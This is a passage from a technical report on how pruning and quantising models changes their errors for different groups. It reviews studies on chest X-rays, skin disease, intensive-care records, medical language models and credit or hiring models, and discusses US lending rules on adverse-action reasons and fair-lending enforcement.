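Here f is the difference between the logarithms of the two diseases' frequencies, and c is the fourth root of their overlap, which is the number of images showing both diseases divided by the number showing either. Emphysema is several times as common as pneumomediastinum, which is air trapped in the middle of the chest (f = 2.04). With no overlap, the formula would give a distance of 0.70. Their actual overlap (c = 0.37) lowers the predicted distance to 0.45, but the measured distance was only 0.18, possibly because the network recognises pneumomediastinum partly by signs of emphysema. If so, pneumomediastinum would be easier to miss in a patient who has it alone, but these scores can't show whether that happens.

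Holste and colleagues also looked for the individual X-rays that pruning affected most. For each image, they compared how the original networks and the 90% sparse ones ranked the possible diseases, then picked out the 5% of images where the two rankings agreed least. The five rarest labels were 3 to 15 times as common among these images as among the rest, and images with four or more diseases were 3.2 times as common.

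Six radiologists then examined 240 X-rays, half of them from the low-agreement set. The paper's abstract reports that the radiologists found the low-agreement images harder to diagnose, lower in quality and less reliably labelled, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They fully agreed with the label for 55% of the low-agreement images and 57.5% of the others, a difference of three X-rays. The low rate of full agreement in both sets is more worrying, because it casts doubt on many of the labels used to score the networks.

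### Rare diseases and small patient groups

Training images can be scarce for both rare diseases and small groups of patients, but the resulting errors require different tests. A classifier has a separate output for each disease, so an engineer can use the ordinary disease labels to see that it has stopped finding hernias. If it starts to miss pneumonia in one group of patients, the overall pneumonia score may hardly change. Because the classifier usually has no output for ethnicity or age, the engineer needs records of who belongs to the group to find the problem.

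The two problems also combine. Suppose a test set has 10,000 patients, of whom 1 in 200 has a certain disease and 1 in 20 belongs to a certain group. If the model finds 80% of the 50 patients with the disease, the margin of error on that figure is about 11 percentage points either way. The group has 500 patients, but if the disease is equally common among them, only two or three have it, which is too few for a useful estimate of the share the model finds in that group.

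Real medical test sets can include even fewer patients from some groups. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, which compares language models of different sizes, includes a racial equity check on a data set with one Asian and two Black patients. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory. Collecting more images of a rare disease may not help a small patient group, because the new images might all come from the majority group.

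### Skin disease at 8 and 4 bits

In *FairQuant*, Woergaard and Selvan (2026) measured how quantisation affects different groups of patients. They used two data sets. Fitzpatrick17k has 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions and records each patient's skin type on a six-point scale from light to dark. ISIC 2019 has 25,331 close-up images of skin lesions in nine categories and records each patient's sex as female, male or unknown. The table shows results for post-training quantisation of the weights. Each cell gives average accuracy, accuracy for the worst group, and the gap between the best and worst groups in percentage points.

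| Network and data | Original | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny, Fitzpatrick17k | 53.0 / 47.0 / 12.1 | 53.0 / 47.0 / 12.0 | 45.5 / 40.2 / 10.6 |
| TinyViT, Fitzpatrick17k | 56.3 / 50.0 / 12.6 | 55.5 / 49.5 / 12.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 / 1.9 |
| ResNet-18, Fitzpatrick17k | 50.6 / 44.1 / 12.9 | 50.5 / 44.0 / 13.0 | 23.4 / 19.0 / 8.9 |
| DeiT-Tiny, ISIC 2019 | 81.3 / 81.0 / 0.8 | 81.3 / 81.0 / 0.7 | 81.4 / 79.1 / 5.7 |
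| TinyViT, ISIC 2019 | 84.8 / 82.9 / 4.4 | 84.6 / 82.5 / 4.8 | 53.3 / 47.6 / 9.1 |
| ResNet-50, ISIC 2019 | 76.8 / 75.8 / 2.7 | 76.4 / 75.9 / 1.3 | 57.8 / 51.9 / 13.9 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed almost nothing. At 4 bits, the gap between skin types narrowed in all three networks, but only because accuracy fell for everyone. TinyViT had the smallest gap, 1.9 points, when it was wrong 97% of the time.

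DeiT-Tiny on ISIC 2019 is the worrying case. At 4 bits, its average accuracy rose by 0.1 points, but the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 0.8 to 5.7 points. The worst group lost 1.9 points and the best gained 3.0. This result comes from one trained network, and the table doesn't show which groups did best and worst. One of the three groups consists of patients whose sex wasn't recorded, so the gap might not be between women and men.

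Woergaard and Selvan's own method gives more bits to the weights that matter most to any one group. It then trains the network for another 10 epochs (passes through the training data) with a penalty on the difference between the groups' losses. At about 5 bits per weight, DeiT-Tiny reached 83.8% accuracy on ISIC 2019 and 82.9% for the worst group, both higher than the original network's. ResNet-50's accuracy also rose, from 76.8% to 84.9%, which Woergaard and Selvan attribute to the additional training. The networks in the table didn't get this additional training, so comparing them with these results doesn't show how much of the gain came from considering groups.

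### Compression used to narrow a gap

Some researchers compress a model in order to make it fairer. *FairPrune* (2022) removes weights that matter a lot to the better-served group and little to the other. Guo, Jia and colleagues, in *FairQuantize*, round such weights instead, each to the nearest power of two. Their score for a weight is

½ (Δθ)² × (h_u − β h_p)

where Δθ is how far rounding moves the weight, and h_u and h_p are the curvatures of the loss along that weight for the worse-served and better-served groups. The setting β controls how much harm to the better-served group the method will accept. The weights with the lowest scores are rounded first. If β is 1 and Δθ is the same for two weights, one with curvatures h_u = 0.2 and h_p = 1.0 has a negative score and goes early, while one with h_u = 1.0 and h_p = 0.3 stays at full precision for longer. This deliberately uses the unequal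 curvatures that Tran and colleagues blamed for accidental harm.

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on Fitzpatrick17k, using a VGG-11 network that did better on dark skin than on light. ME-FairPrune combines FairPrune with a different way of training. Recall is the share of true cases that the network finds, precision is the share of its positive predictions that are right, and F1 combines the two.

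| Method | Recall, light skin | Recall, dark skin | F1, light skin | F1, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.495 | 0.581 | 0.473 | 0.546 |
| FairPrune | 0.477 | 0.519 | 0.459 | 0.507 |
| ME-FairPrune | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| FairQuantize | 0.493 | 0.537 | 0.493 | 0.537 |

FairPrune halved the gap in recall but found fewer true cases in both groups. FairQuantize narrowed the gap mainly by missing more cases on dark skin, although F1 on light skin improved. Only ME-FairPrune found clearly more cases in the worse-served group. A clinic would have good reason to reject a method that narrows the gap by missing more disease in one group without finding more in the other.

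The main fairness measure in this comparison is the difference in true positive rates, which FairQuantize lowered from 0.361 to 0.269 according to the results table. (The text gives 0.283, but its 25.5% improvement matches the table.) Both table figures are far larger than the overall gap in recall, so the measure probably averages the gaps for each disease. Fitzpatrick17k has about 145 photographs per disease, divided between training and testing and between the two skin-tone groups, so many of those gaps must be calculated from only a few patients.

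On ISIC 2019, FairQuantize raised recall from 0.721 to 0.835 for women and from 0.725 to 0.849 for men. Rounding weights is very unlikely to have caused these gains, and Guo and colleagues credit the retraining between rounding steps. The original network with the same extra training would be a better baseline. FairQuantize isn't meant to save memory, and on Fitzpatrick17k it left 80% of the weights unrounded.

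*Achieving Fairness Through Channel Pruning for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2024) reports a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness whenever its pruning method was added to an existing approach. However, *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, a systematic review, describes a comparison of ten bias-reduction methods on nine medical data sets in which none was significantly better than ordinary training. *FairCompressAgent* (2026) instead makes 40 compressed versions of a skin-disease classifier and chooses between them by weighing accuracy, fairness between skin tones and efficiency according to the user's needs.

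### What a pruned skin-lesion model relies on

In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023) asked whether pruning changes the medical signs behind a diagnosis. They trained an Inception network to tell malignant from benign lesions in HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin images. They then repeatedly removed a tenth of the remaining weights and trained the network further after each removal.

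At each stage, they looked in the network's internal activity for directions that corresponded to signs dermatologists use, such as a blue-whitish veil over the lesion. They scored every image on each sign and trained a linear classifier to predict the diagnosis from those scores. The table lists the signs with the largest weights in that classifier.

| Weights left | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
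| 100% | Blue-whitish veil, irregular streaks, regression structures | Typical pigment network, regular streaks, regular dots and globules |
| 90% | Atypical pigment network, blue-whitish veil, irregular dots and globules | Typical pigment network, regression structures, regular dots and globules |
| 72.9% | Irregular streaks, atypical pigment network, regression structures | Regular streaks, typical pigment network, regular dots and globules |
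| 23% | Atypical pigment network, typical pigment network, irregular streaks | Regular streaks, regular dots and globules, irregular dots and globules |

When pruned to 23% of its weights, the model counted a typical pigment network as evidence of malignancy, although the two have no clinical link. Ghosh and Batmanghelich conclude that drastic pruning makes the model rely on the wrong signs.

The drift isn't steady, though. After removal of the first tenth of the weights, regression structures, a sign of malignancy in the original network, counted towards a benign diagnosis. At 72.9% they no longer did, and the list of benign signs again matched the original's. Some of these changes may be noise, especially as many of the signs occur together and a linear classifier can easily shift weight between them. The method also shows which signs someone can read from the network's activity, but the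 network's final layer may use others. The study doesn't compare groups of patients.

### Intensive-care records

Researchers studying compression on patient records have paid even less attention to groups. Liu, Zheng and Sepulveda (2021), in *Using Artificial Neural Network Condensation to Facilitate Adaptation of Machine Learning*, predicted deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care data for 33,798 adults, 10.9% of whom died. They scored each model by the probability that it ranked a random patient who died above a random survivor.

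A small feedforward network scored 0.82. Removing half of its neurons early in training lowered this to 0.81, and rounding the finished network to 8 bits left it at 0.82. A second network, which processes the measurements in time order, scored 0.836, and a pruned version of it scored 0.853.

The study reports no results by subgroup, even though 56% of the patients were men and the test set of 5,070 patients should include about 550 deaths, which would be enough for a reasonable comparison of men and women. Even with an unchanged ranking score, the predicted risks could have become less accurate, and an alarm set at a fixed level could go off for different patients. The models were also tiny before compression, with the larger file at 767 kB, which any phone could store.

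### Quantised medical language models

Twagirayezu and Mitra tested five language models of 7 to 8 billion weights, three of them adapted to medicine. At 8 bits, no multiple-choice score fell by more than 1.9% in relative terms. At 4 bits, the medical model BioMistral lost 19.7% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. They take this as evidence that medical training doesn't protect a model from compression damage.

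But BioMistral's score fell from 21.3% to 17.1%, and both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Another medical model, Med42, scored 27.2% at full precision and 56.1% at 4 bits when the researchers calibrated it on medical questions. The full-precision model probably often failed to answer in the format that the test expected, since quantisation can't have doubled its medical knowledge. The same calibration cut Med42's score on US licensing questions from 61.0% to 26.6%, so the method needs care even if the earlier gain is an artefact.

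The study also separated conversations by medical risk. Qwen2.5 7B lost 3% overall at 4 bits but 27% on emergencies, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 23% overall but less than 3% on emergencies. Neither pattern is reliable, because there were only 19 emergency conversations and each model graded its own answers. The study doesn't break results down by patient group.

Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers across patient groups in *mFARM*. They gave four models of similar size real hospital cases, asking in 1,020 test cases whether the patient needed emergency care and in 273 whether the patient needed opioid painkillers. They wrote each case in 12 versions that differed only in race (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian) and gender (male, female or intersex), plus one that mentioned neither.

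Adappanavar and colleagues' fairness score combines five measures of how much these details change the model's answers, and 1 is perfect. The score rose in all eight combinations of model and task at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it rose in six and fell in two. BioMistral's triage score, for instance, rose from 0.474 to 0.767, while BioLlama's fell from 0.847 to 0.753. They conclude that quantisation doesn't harm fairness and often improves it, perhaps by disrupting stereotypes.

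The way they calculate the score suggests another explanation. Two of the five measures use an effect size of the form

(cases scored higher − cases scored lower) / all cases

This ignores the size of the differences. If mentioning that a patient is Black raised the predicted probability by 0.001 in every case, the effect size would be 1, the maximum. If quantisation then added errors of around 0.02 that varied between prompts, about half of the differences would be negative and the effect size would drop to nearly 0. Differences that aren't statistically significant count as zero, which raises the score further. Quantisation could therefore improve the score merely by making the answers noisier.

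A model can also score well for fairness by giving everyone the same answer. On the triage task, where half of the correct answers were "yes", three of the four unquantised models were right only 49% to 51% of the time. Fairness scores for such models are weak evidence about a system that a hospital would use. To find out who would lose care, a study would need to report missed emergencies for each group before and after quantisation.

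*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found that 4-bit quantisation had little effect on how consistently eight models answered when the same case was described in different words. The study compared general models with medical ones but did not compare patient groups.

### A move to another hospital

None of these experiments tested a compressed model on data from a second hospital. Holste and colleagues had X-rays from two sources but trained and tested models on each one separately. A new hospital may have different scanners and patients, and Shen and colleagues found, using office photographs, that a pruned network can lose far more accuracy when the camera changes.

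The number of people with each disease also varies between hospitals, so the same loss of accuracy on a rare disease affects more patients in a specialist centre with many cases than in a general hospital.

### US rules on changes to a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many diagnostic programs as medical devices. Its current guidance on planned changes to those that use AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer can submit a plan of future changes with its application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. According to the FDA's 2024 notice of an earlier version of the guidance, a plan should describe the changes and how the manufacturer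 will develop, validate and introduce them.

Compression changes a model's weights and can change its outputs, so compressing the model in an authorised device is a change to the device. If the plan covers compression, the manufacturer must carry out the tests it promised but doesn't have to apply again. If not, the need for a new application usually depends, for most devices, on whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer avoids this issue if it compresses the model before first applying and its evidence comes from the compressed version. This follows from the general rules, not from an FDA decision about compression, and the guidance is not binding.

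The FDA is also working on broader guidance about managing AI devices throughout their life, but it has put the final version on the lower-priority B-list of its planned publications. Until then, much depends on which tests manufacturers write into their plans. The 4-bit DeiT-Tiny would have passed a plan that required only unchanged average accuracy, even though the gap between its best and worst groups had grown sevenfold.

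## Credit and other decisions from tabular data

Decisions about loans and jobs often start from a table, with a row for each person and columns such as income, debts or years of experience. A network that takes a few dozen such numbers as input can be tiny, so compressing it saves far less than compressing an image classifier or a language model. There is little research on compression in this area. The most detailed study contains no credit data, and the available credit tests were run by prompting general-purpose language models. Lending raises its own problem because a US lender must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, and compression can change those reasons without changing the refusal.

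### Three small networks

In *Downsized and Compromised?*, Kamal and Talbert (2025) trained small networks for three tasks. The first is to predict who will reoffend within two years, using 16,512 records of Black and White defendants from COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that US judges and parole officers use. The second is to predict who is severely injured, using data on 50,644 patients at a trauma centre. The third is to predict who gets hired, using data on 68,221 job applicants.

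They made 8-bit versions with quantisation-aware training. They also pruned the smallest weights, to 80% sparsity for COMPAS and 95% for the other two datasets, and fine-tuned the pruned models. The table gives averages over ten runs. The positive cases for recall are reoffenders, severe injuries and hires.

| Data | Version | Accuracy | Recall | Agreement with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Original | 82.6% | 82.9% | – |
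| COMPAS | 8-bit | 82.0% | 82.9% | 89.6% |
| COMPAS | Pruned | 70.8% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| Trauma | Original | 84.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Trauma | 8-bit | 83.8% | 72.4% | 96.0% |
| Trauma | Pruned | 83.6% | 68.7% | 92.4% |
| Hiring | Original | 77.8% | 82.1% | – |
| Hiring | 8-bit | 77.8% | 82.2% | 97.0% |
| Hiring | Pruned | 77.8% | 81.2% | 95.4% |

The 8-bit COMPAS network was almost as accurate as the original but gave a different prediction for about one defendant in ten. The prediction is binary, so every change either introduced an error or corrected one. The figures imply that compression introduced errors for about 5.5% of defendants and corrected them for 4.9%.

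The trauma result is more worrying because pruning raised the share of severe injuries that the network missed from 26.8% to 31.3%, while lowering accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell so little because the pruned network also raised fewer false alarms. Lowering the threshold for calling an injury severe might recover many of the missed cases.

Both compressed versions had extra training, but the study has no uncompressed network with the same training, so some of the flips might have happened without any rounding or pruning. There was also little reason to compress these networks, which originally took up only about 0.25 MB. Pruning reduced that to about 0.24 MB, because the software stored each zero as a full 32-bit number. The 8-bit versions took up 0.03 MB.

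### What the chi-squared test detects

Kamal and Talbert propose a statistical check on whether a compressed model is faithful, by which they mean that it behaves like the original. Their chi-squared test compares how many people each version assigns to each answer. If O is an observed count and E the count expected if both versions gave that answer equally often, the test statistic is

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

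They call a compression unfaithful if the p-value is 0.05 or less. The counts below are for the women in one COMPAS run.

| Prediction | Original | 8-bit | Expected for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will not reoffend | 367 | 392 | 379.5 |
| Will reoffend | 238 | 213 | 225.5 |

Every count differs from its expected value by 12.5, so χ² = 2 × 12.5²/379.5 + 2 × 12.5²/225.5 = 2.21. With two versions and two answers, χ² must reach 3.84 to be significant. The p-value is about 0.14, so the 8-bit network passes the test, even though it predicted reoffending for 25 fewer women.

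But this test is meant for two separate groups, and here both columns describe the same 605 women. Suppose the prediction changed for 63 of them, about a tenth, with 44 moving to lower risk and 19 to higher risk, which gives the same net change of 25. If changes were equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur well under 1% of the time. A paired test, such as the permutation test that Hua and colleagues used for language models, would have detected the shift. Neither kind of test would detect anything if 30 women moved in each direction.

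The size of the test set also affects whether a shift is significant. For COMPAS, the test flagged the 8-bit network in only one run of ten, although its predictions differed from the original's for 10% of defendants. For the hiring data, it flagged the 8-bit network in eight runs of ten, although the predictions differed for only 3% of applicants. Kamal and Talbert see the hiring result as a sign that high agreement can hide a systematic change. However, the hiring test set is about four times as large, so by the formula above, a shift of about 1.2 percentage points in the share of positive predictions is significant there, compared with about 2.4 points for COMPAS.

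The hiring shifts probably also differed in direction from run to run. On average, the 8-bit networks repeated 97.4% of the original networks' positive predictions, and 97.3% of the 8-bit networks' positive predictions were also positive in the originals. The total number of positives therefore barely changed on average, even though it shifted significantly in most individual runs. Extra training that randomly raises or lowers each network's decision threshold would produce this pattern.

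Kamal and Talbert then applied the test to groups in the COMPAS data. The pruned network failed in nine or ten of ten runs for each of race, sex and age, which is unsurprising because it had lost 12 points of accuracy. The 8-bit network failed once for race, once for sex and three times for age. They report that the change by race came entirely from Black defendants, but this rests on a single run. Ten tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time, so the single failures for race and sex could be due to chance. The three failures for age are harder to attribute to chance.

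Their other fairness measure adds the gap between groups in true positive rates to the gap in false positive rates. On the hiring data, pruning raised this sum from 0.026 to 0.044 for men compared with everyone else, and lowered it from 0.043 to 0.018 for older compared with younger applicants. Most of the other changes were small compared with the variation between runs. The measure is hard to estimate from small samples. For COMPAS, its value on a validation set of about 2,500 people differed from its value on the test set by 15% to 70% on average, depending on the group and version. A lender with only a few thousand past applicants would have the same difficulty.

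### Income and loan questions for language models

Hua and colleagues included two tasks based on tables in their tests of quantised language models. In one, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers vary only the person's gender or race. In the other, the model predicts whether a person will default on a loan, and the researchers vary gender or whether the person is between 25 and 40 years old. Quantisation had a negligible effect on the average bias scores for both tasks.

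The averages can miss changes to individual answers, because opposite changes can cancel out. An applicant whose prediction changes from "will repay" to "will default" is not helped by the opposite change for someone else. Simple 4-bit rounding could raise or lower a model's uncertainty about a loan question by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and across the whole study, uncertain answers were the most likely to flip.

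Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that quantisation makes models less fair, but their results on the income task were mixed. Across four models and seven quantisation settings, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes grew in 19 of the 28 comparisons, shrank in 7 and stayed the same in 2. Twelve of the 19 increases came from two models whose gaps started at only 1.0 and 0.4 percentage points. Because a gap can't fall below zero, almost any disturbance would widen gaps that small. For the other two models, the gap grew seven times and shrank six times.

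Marcuzzi and colleagues found a more consistent effect when they asked models to choose which group of people should receive some advantage, and allowed them to decline. Stronger quantisation made all four models decline less often. When the researchers described one person at a time and measured the probability of a favourable "yes", quantisation changed the largest difference between groups by less than two points. The second test is closer to real use, because a lender would normally assess one applicant at a time.

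### Do lenders compress their models?

Public evidence that lenders prune or quantise their scoring models is hard to find, and most would save very little by doing so. Lenders are more likely to compress language models that read documents such as bank statements, because these are large enough for compression to cut costs.

Many lenders use tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. Pruning a tree means removing questions that improve its predictions too little, usually while building the model and mainly to stop it from fitting noise. One common rule chooses the tree that minimises

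error rate + α × number of leaves

where the leaves are the end points of the tree and α is the penalty for each one. Every extra question adds a leaf. Suppose there are 10,000 applicants and α is 0.001. One question lowers the error rate from 12% to 11% among 2,000 people, which prevents 20 errors and lowers the overall error rate by 0.002. Another lowers it from 40% to 10% among 20 people with very short credit histories, which prevents 6 errors and lowers the overall rate by 0.0006. The rule keeps the first question and deletes the second.

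Pruning a tree can therefore also harm a small group more than others, because a split that helps few people rarely outweighs its penalty. With only 20 people, though, the apparent improvement could be due to chance, and this kind of pruning is meant to remove splits that help only by chance. The experiments on pruned networks are poor evidence about tree ensembles, because pruning removes individual weights from networks but whole splits from trees.

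Distillation is easier to transfer. Kamal and Talbert describe its original form, in which a large model labels a large amount of artificial data and a small model learns from those labels. The large model could also be a tree ensemble.

### A refusal with a different reason

An invented scorecard shows how compression can change the reason for a decision. It adds 1.40 × income, −0.69 × card use and −0.71 × recent enquiries, and the lender refuses anyone whose total is below zero. Card use is the share of the applicant's credit limit already spent, and enquiries are lenders' recent checks of the applicant's credit file. Each factor is scaled so that the average applicant is at zero. With 4-bit weights, the step between available weight values is 1.40/7 = 0.2.

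| Factor | Applicant's value | Original weight | Contribution | 4-bit weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.400 | 1.4 | 1.400 |
| Card use | 1.1 | −0.69 | −0.759 | −0.6 | −0.660 |
| Recent enquiries | 1.0 | −0.71 | −0.710 | −0.8 | −0.800 |
| Total | | | −0.069 | | −0.060 |

Both versions refuse the applicant, with nearly the same score. Card use counts most against the applicant in the original, but recent enquiries count most in the 4-bit version. The two negative weights lie on either side of −0.7, the midpoint between two grid points, so rounding increases the difference between them from 0.02 to 0.2. At 8 bits, the grid points are only about 0.011 apart, and card use remains the main reason for the refusal.

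A real scorecard with only three weights would be too small to need quantising, but the same thing could happen in a larger model with many factors of similar importance. A check of accuracy or agreement would miss it if every decision stayed the same.

### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed federal rule, Regulation B, and publishes an official commentary on it. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must disclose the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's statement that telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient.

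According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, but doesn't have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, a notice could just list "recent enquiries". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

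These rules require reasons to be faithful to the model that made the decision, even if they differ from those calculated from an earlier, uncompressed model. A lender that uses the 4-bit scorecard should therefore calculate its reasons from the 4-bit weights. The danger is that the lender compresses the model but keeps using explanation software built for the original.

Pruning makes this mistake more obvious. If the lender deletes the smallest weight, card use no longer affects the score. An applicant with an income value of 0.4 and the same other values as before would score 0.56 − 0.71 = −0.15 and be refused. Card use would be the main reason under the original scorecard, but the pruned scorecard does not use it at all.

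The commentary accepts two methods for choosing the reasons, and any others that give substantially similar results. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, which is zero for every factor in the example, and the other uses the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed average 0.5 on income, 0.6 on card use and 0.4 on enquiries, which gives a total of 0.002. In the original model, the applicant then falls short by 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.345 on card use and 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.426 on enquiries.

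By this second method, enquiries were already the main reason before compression. Two accepted methods can therefore give different main reasons for the same model, so a changed reason doesn't always mean compression had an unusual effect. A notice listing both factors would also be the same before and after quantisation. The change matters most when a factor drops off the list, which is more likely if the model has many factors.

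On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on these notices, one about credit decisions based on complex algorithms and one about the proper use of its sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender can't excuse a failure to comply by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Withdrawing a circular doesn't amend the regulation, and the commentary on notices contains no exception for complex models. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has published advice on how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

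### Unequal errors without intent

Suppose a lender compresses its model, and wrongful refusals rise from 5% to 6% among White applicants and from 8% to 12% among Black applicants. The model doesn't use race, and the lender didn't intend this result. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Until 2026, Regulation B included an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The lender might have struggled to justify the extra refusals if compression had saved only a few megabytes.

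The CFPB removed that test in a final rule of April 22, 2026. The regulation now states that the Act does not create liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on July 21, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), and the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. It now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

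This removes much of the federal legal pressure on lenders to evaluate compressed models by group, because the harm in nearly all the experiments in this report was unintended. The courts could still restore the test. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the rule in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on October 29. Neither case appears to have led to a ruling by early December.

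### Bank guidance and the EU AI Act

US bank regulators also publish guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or harms customers by relying on a faulty model. On April 17, 2026, three federal agencies replaced guidance from 2011. The FDIC expects the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to its *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

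The new guidance is not binding. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's statement that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker). It would still cover a compressed neural network that only produces a credit score, but not a quantised language model that writes an assessment of an applicant, although lenders have far more reason to compress the language model.

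The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, with an exception for fraud detection. The high-risk list also covers hiring, some assessments of the risk of reoffending, and emergency triage, so it includes all three tasks that Kamal and Talbert studied. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and reach and declare a suitable level of accuracy. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. From then on, a provider that compresses a credit model will need to make sure that its documentation and accuracy figures describe the compressed version.

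## Compressing with groups in view, and testing the result

Engineers can try to prevent uneven harm by changing how they train the network, which weights they delete, or what the compression method is designed to preserve. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, and most of the methods narrow the gap they target. They vary widely in how much they reduce accuracy and in whether they do better than compressing less.

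### Penalties and extra images during training

Tran and colleagues derived a remedy from their own bound. If every group has the same gradient norm and curvature, every group also has the same ceiling on its excess loss. They therefore train the network to minimise its average loss J(θ; D) under the constraints

‖g_a‖ = ‖g‖ and λ(H_a) = λ(H) for every group a

where g and H describe the whole data set. In practice the constraints become penalties, and training adjusts their strength. The second constraint also evens out how close the groups lie to the decision boundary.

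Calculating gradients and curvatures for every group at every step makes training more than ten times slower. Most of the experiments use a faster version with the constraint J(θ; D_a) = J(θ; D), which only requires each group to have the same average loss. The paper describes the full version as fairer, but its results are mixed. The full version produced a smaller gap between the best and worst groups on two sets of digit images, while the faster version produced a smaller gap on UTKFace by gender (2.3 points, against 4.6 for the full version) and by age.

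Tran and colleagues pruned the small ethnicity classifier described earlier, then applied the low-compute penalty. The table shows the results, with the gap between the best and worst age groups in percentage points.

| Sparsity | Accuracy, ordinary pruning | Accuracy with penalty | Gap, ordinary pruning | Gap with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54.6% | 53.8% | 17.9 | 17.2 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 53.2% | 18.6 | 16.1 |
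| 70% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| 90% | 55.9% | 47.2% | 13.4 | 5.0 |

The large improvement at 90% sparsity came with an 8.7-point drop in accuracy. The averages and gaps imply that the best group's accuracy fell by at least 3.7 points and the worst group's rose by at most 4.7, if it rose at all. On the larger ResNet-50, the penalty narrowed the gaps with little or no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary pruning. Applying the penalty after pruning often worked better than applying it before, and also avoids retraining the full-size network.

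Because the low-compute penalty acts on training loss, it has nothing left to equalise once every group's training loss is near zero, even if the network still performs differently across groups on new photographs, as Bellam and Kim's balanced network did.

Liu and colleagues instead changed the data, and found that several simple forms of data augmentation (adding altered copies of existing images) reduced the unequal harm from quantisation. Extra copies give a small group more influence on the training loss, much as repeating the male photographs did in Tran and colleagues' experiment. But the copies add little variety, so they may not help a group that is both small and hard to learn.

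### Scoring each weight for each group

Ordinary pruning scores a weight by its importance to the data as a whole. Lin, Kim and Joo (2022), in *FairGRAPE*, score it separately for each group k:

I_k,w = (g_w × w)²

Here w is the weight and g_w is the derivative of group k's loss with respect to w, so their product estimates how much that loss would change if w were set to zero. Within each layer, the method records each group's share of the total importance, then builds the set of weights to keep one weight at a time. At each step, it finds the group whose share has fallen by the largest proportion from its original value and adds the weight that matters most to that group.

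In this invented layer, only two of the four weights can stay.

| Weight | Importance to A | Importance to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Pruning by total importance keeps weights 1 and 2, which preserves 89% of the importance for group A and 17% for group B. FairGRAPE also selects weight 1 first, but B then accounts for only 9% of the importance kept, down from 25% before pruning. It therefore selects weight 3 next, and weights 1 and 3 together preserve 61% of the importance for A and 83% for B.

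Lin and colleagues pruned a ResNet-34 to 99% sparsity and tested how well it classified race in FairFace, a collection of photographs with similar numbers of faces from seven racial groups. SNIP, which prunes once using a small batch of data, was the most accurate of four ordinary pruning methods. The last column is the standard deviation of the groups' accuracy losses.

| Network | Average | White | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | Spread of losses |
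|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 72.0% | 73.9% | 59.6% | 66.2% | – |
| SNIP | 62.3% | 74.1% | 44.5% | 34.8% | 10.7 |
| FairGRAPE, race labels | 65.1% | 72.2% | 47.5% | 48.6% | 6.1 |
| FairGRAPE, clusters | 63.5% | 69.7% | 49.2% | 42.8% | 7.4 |

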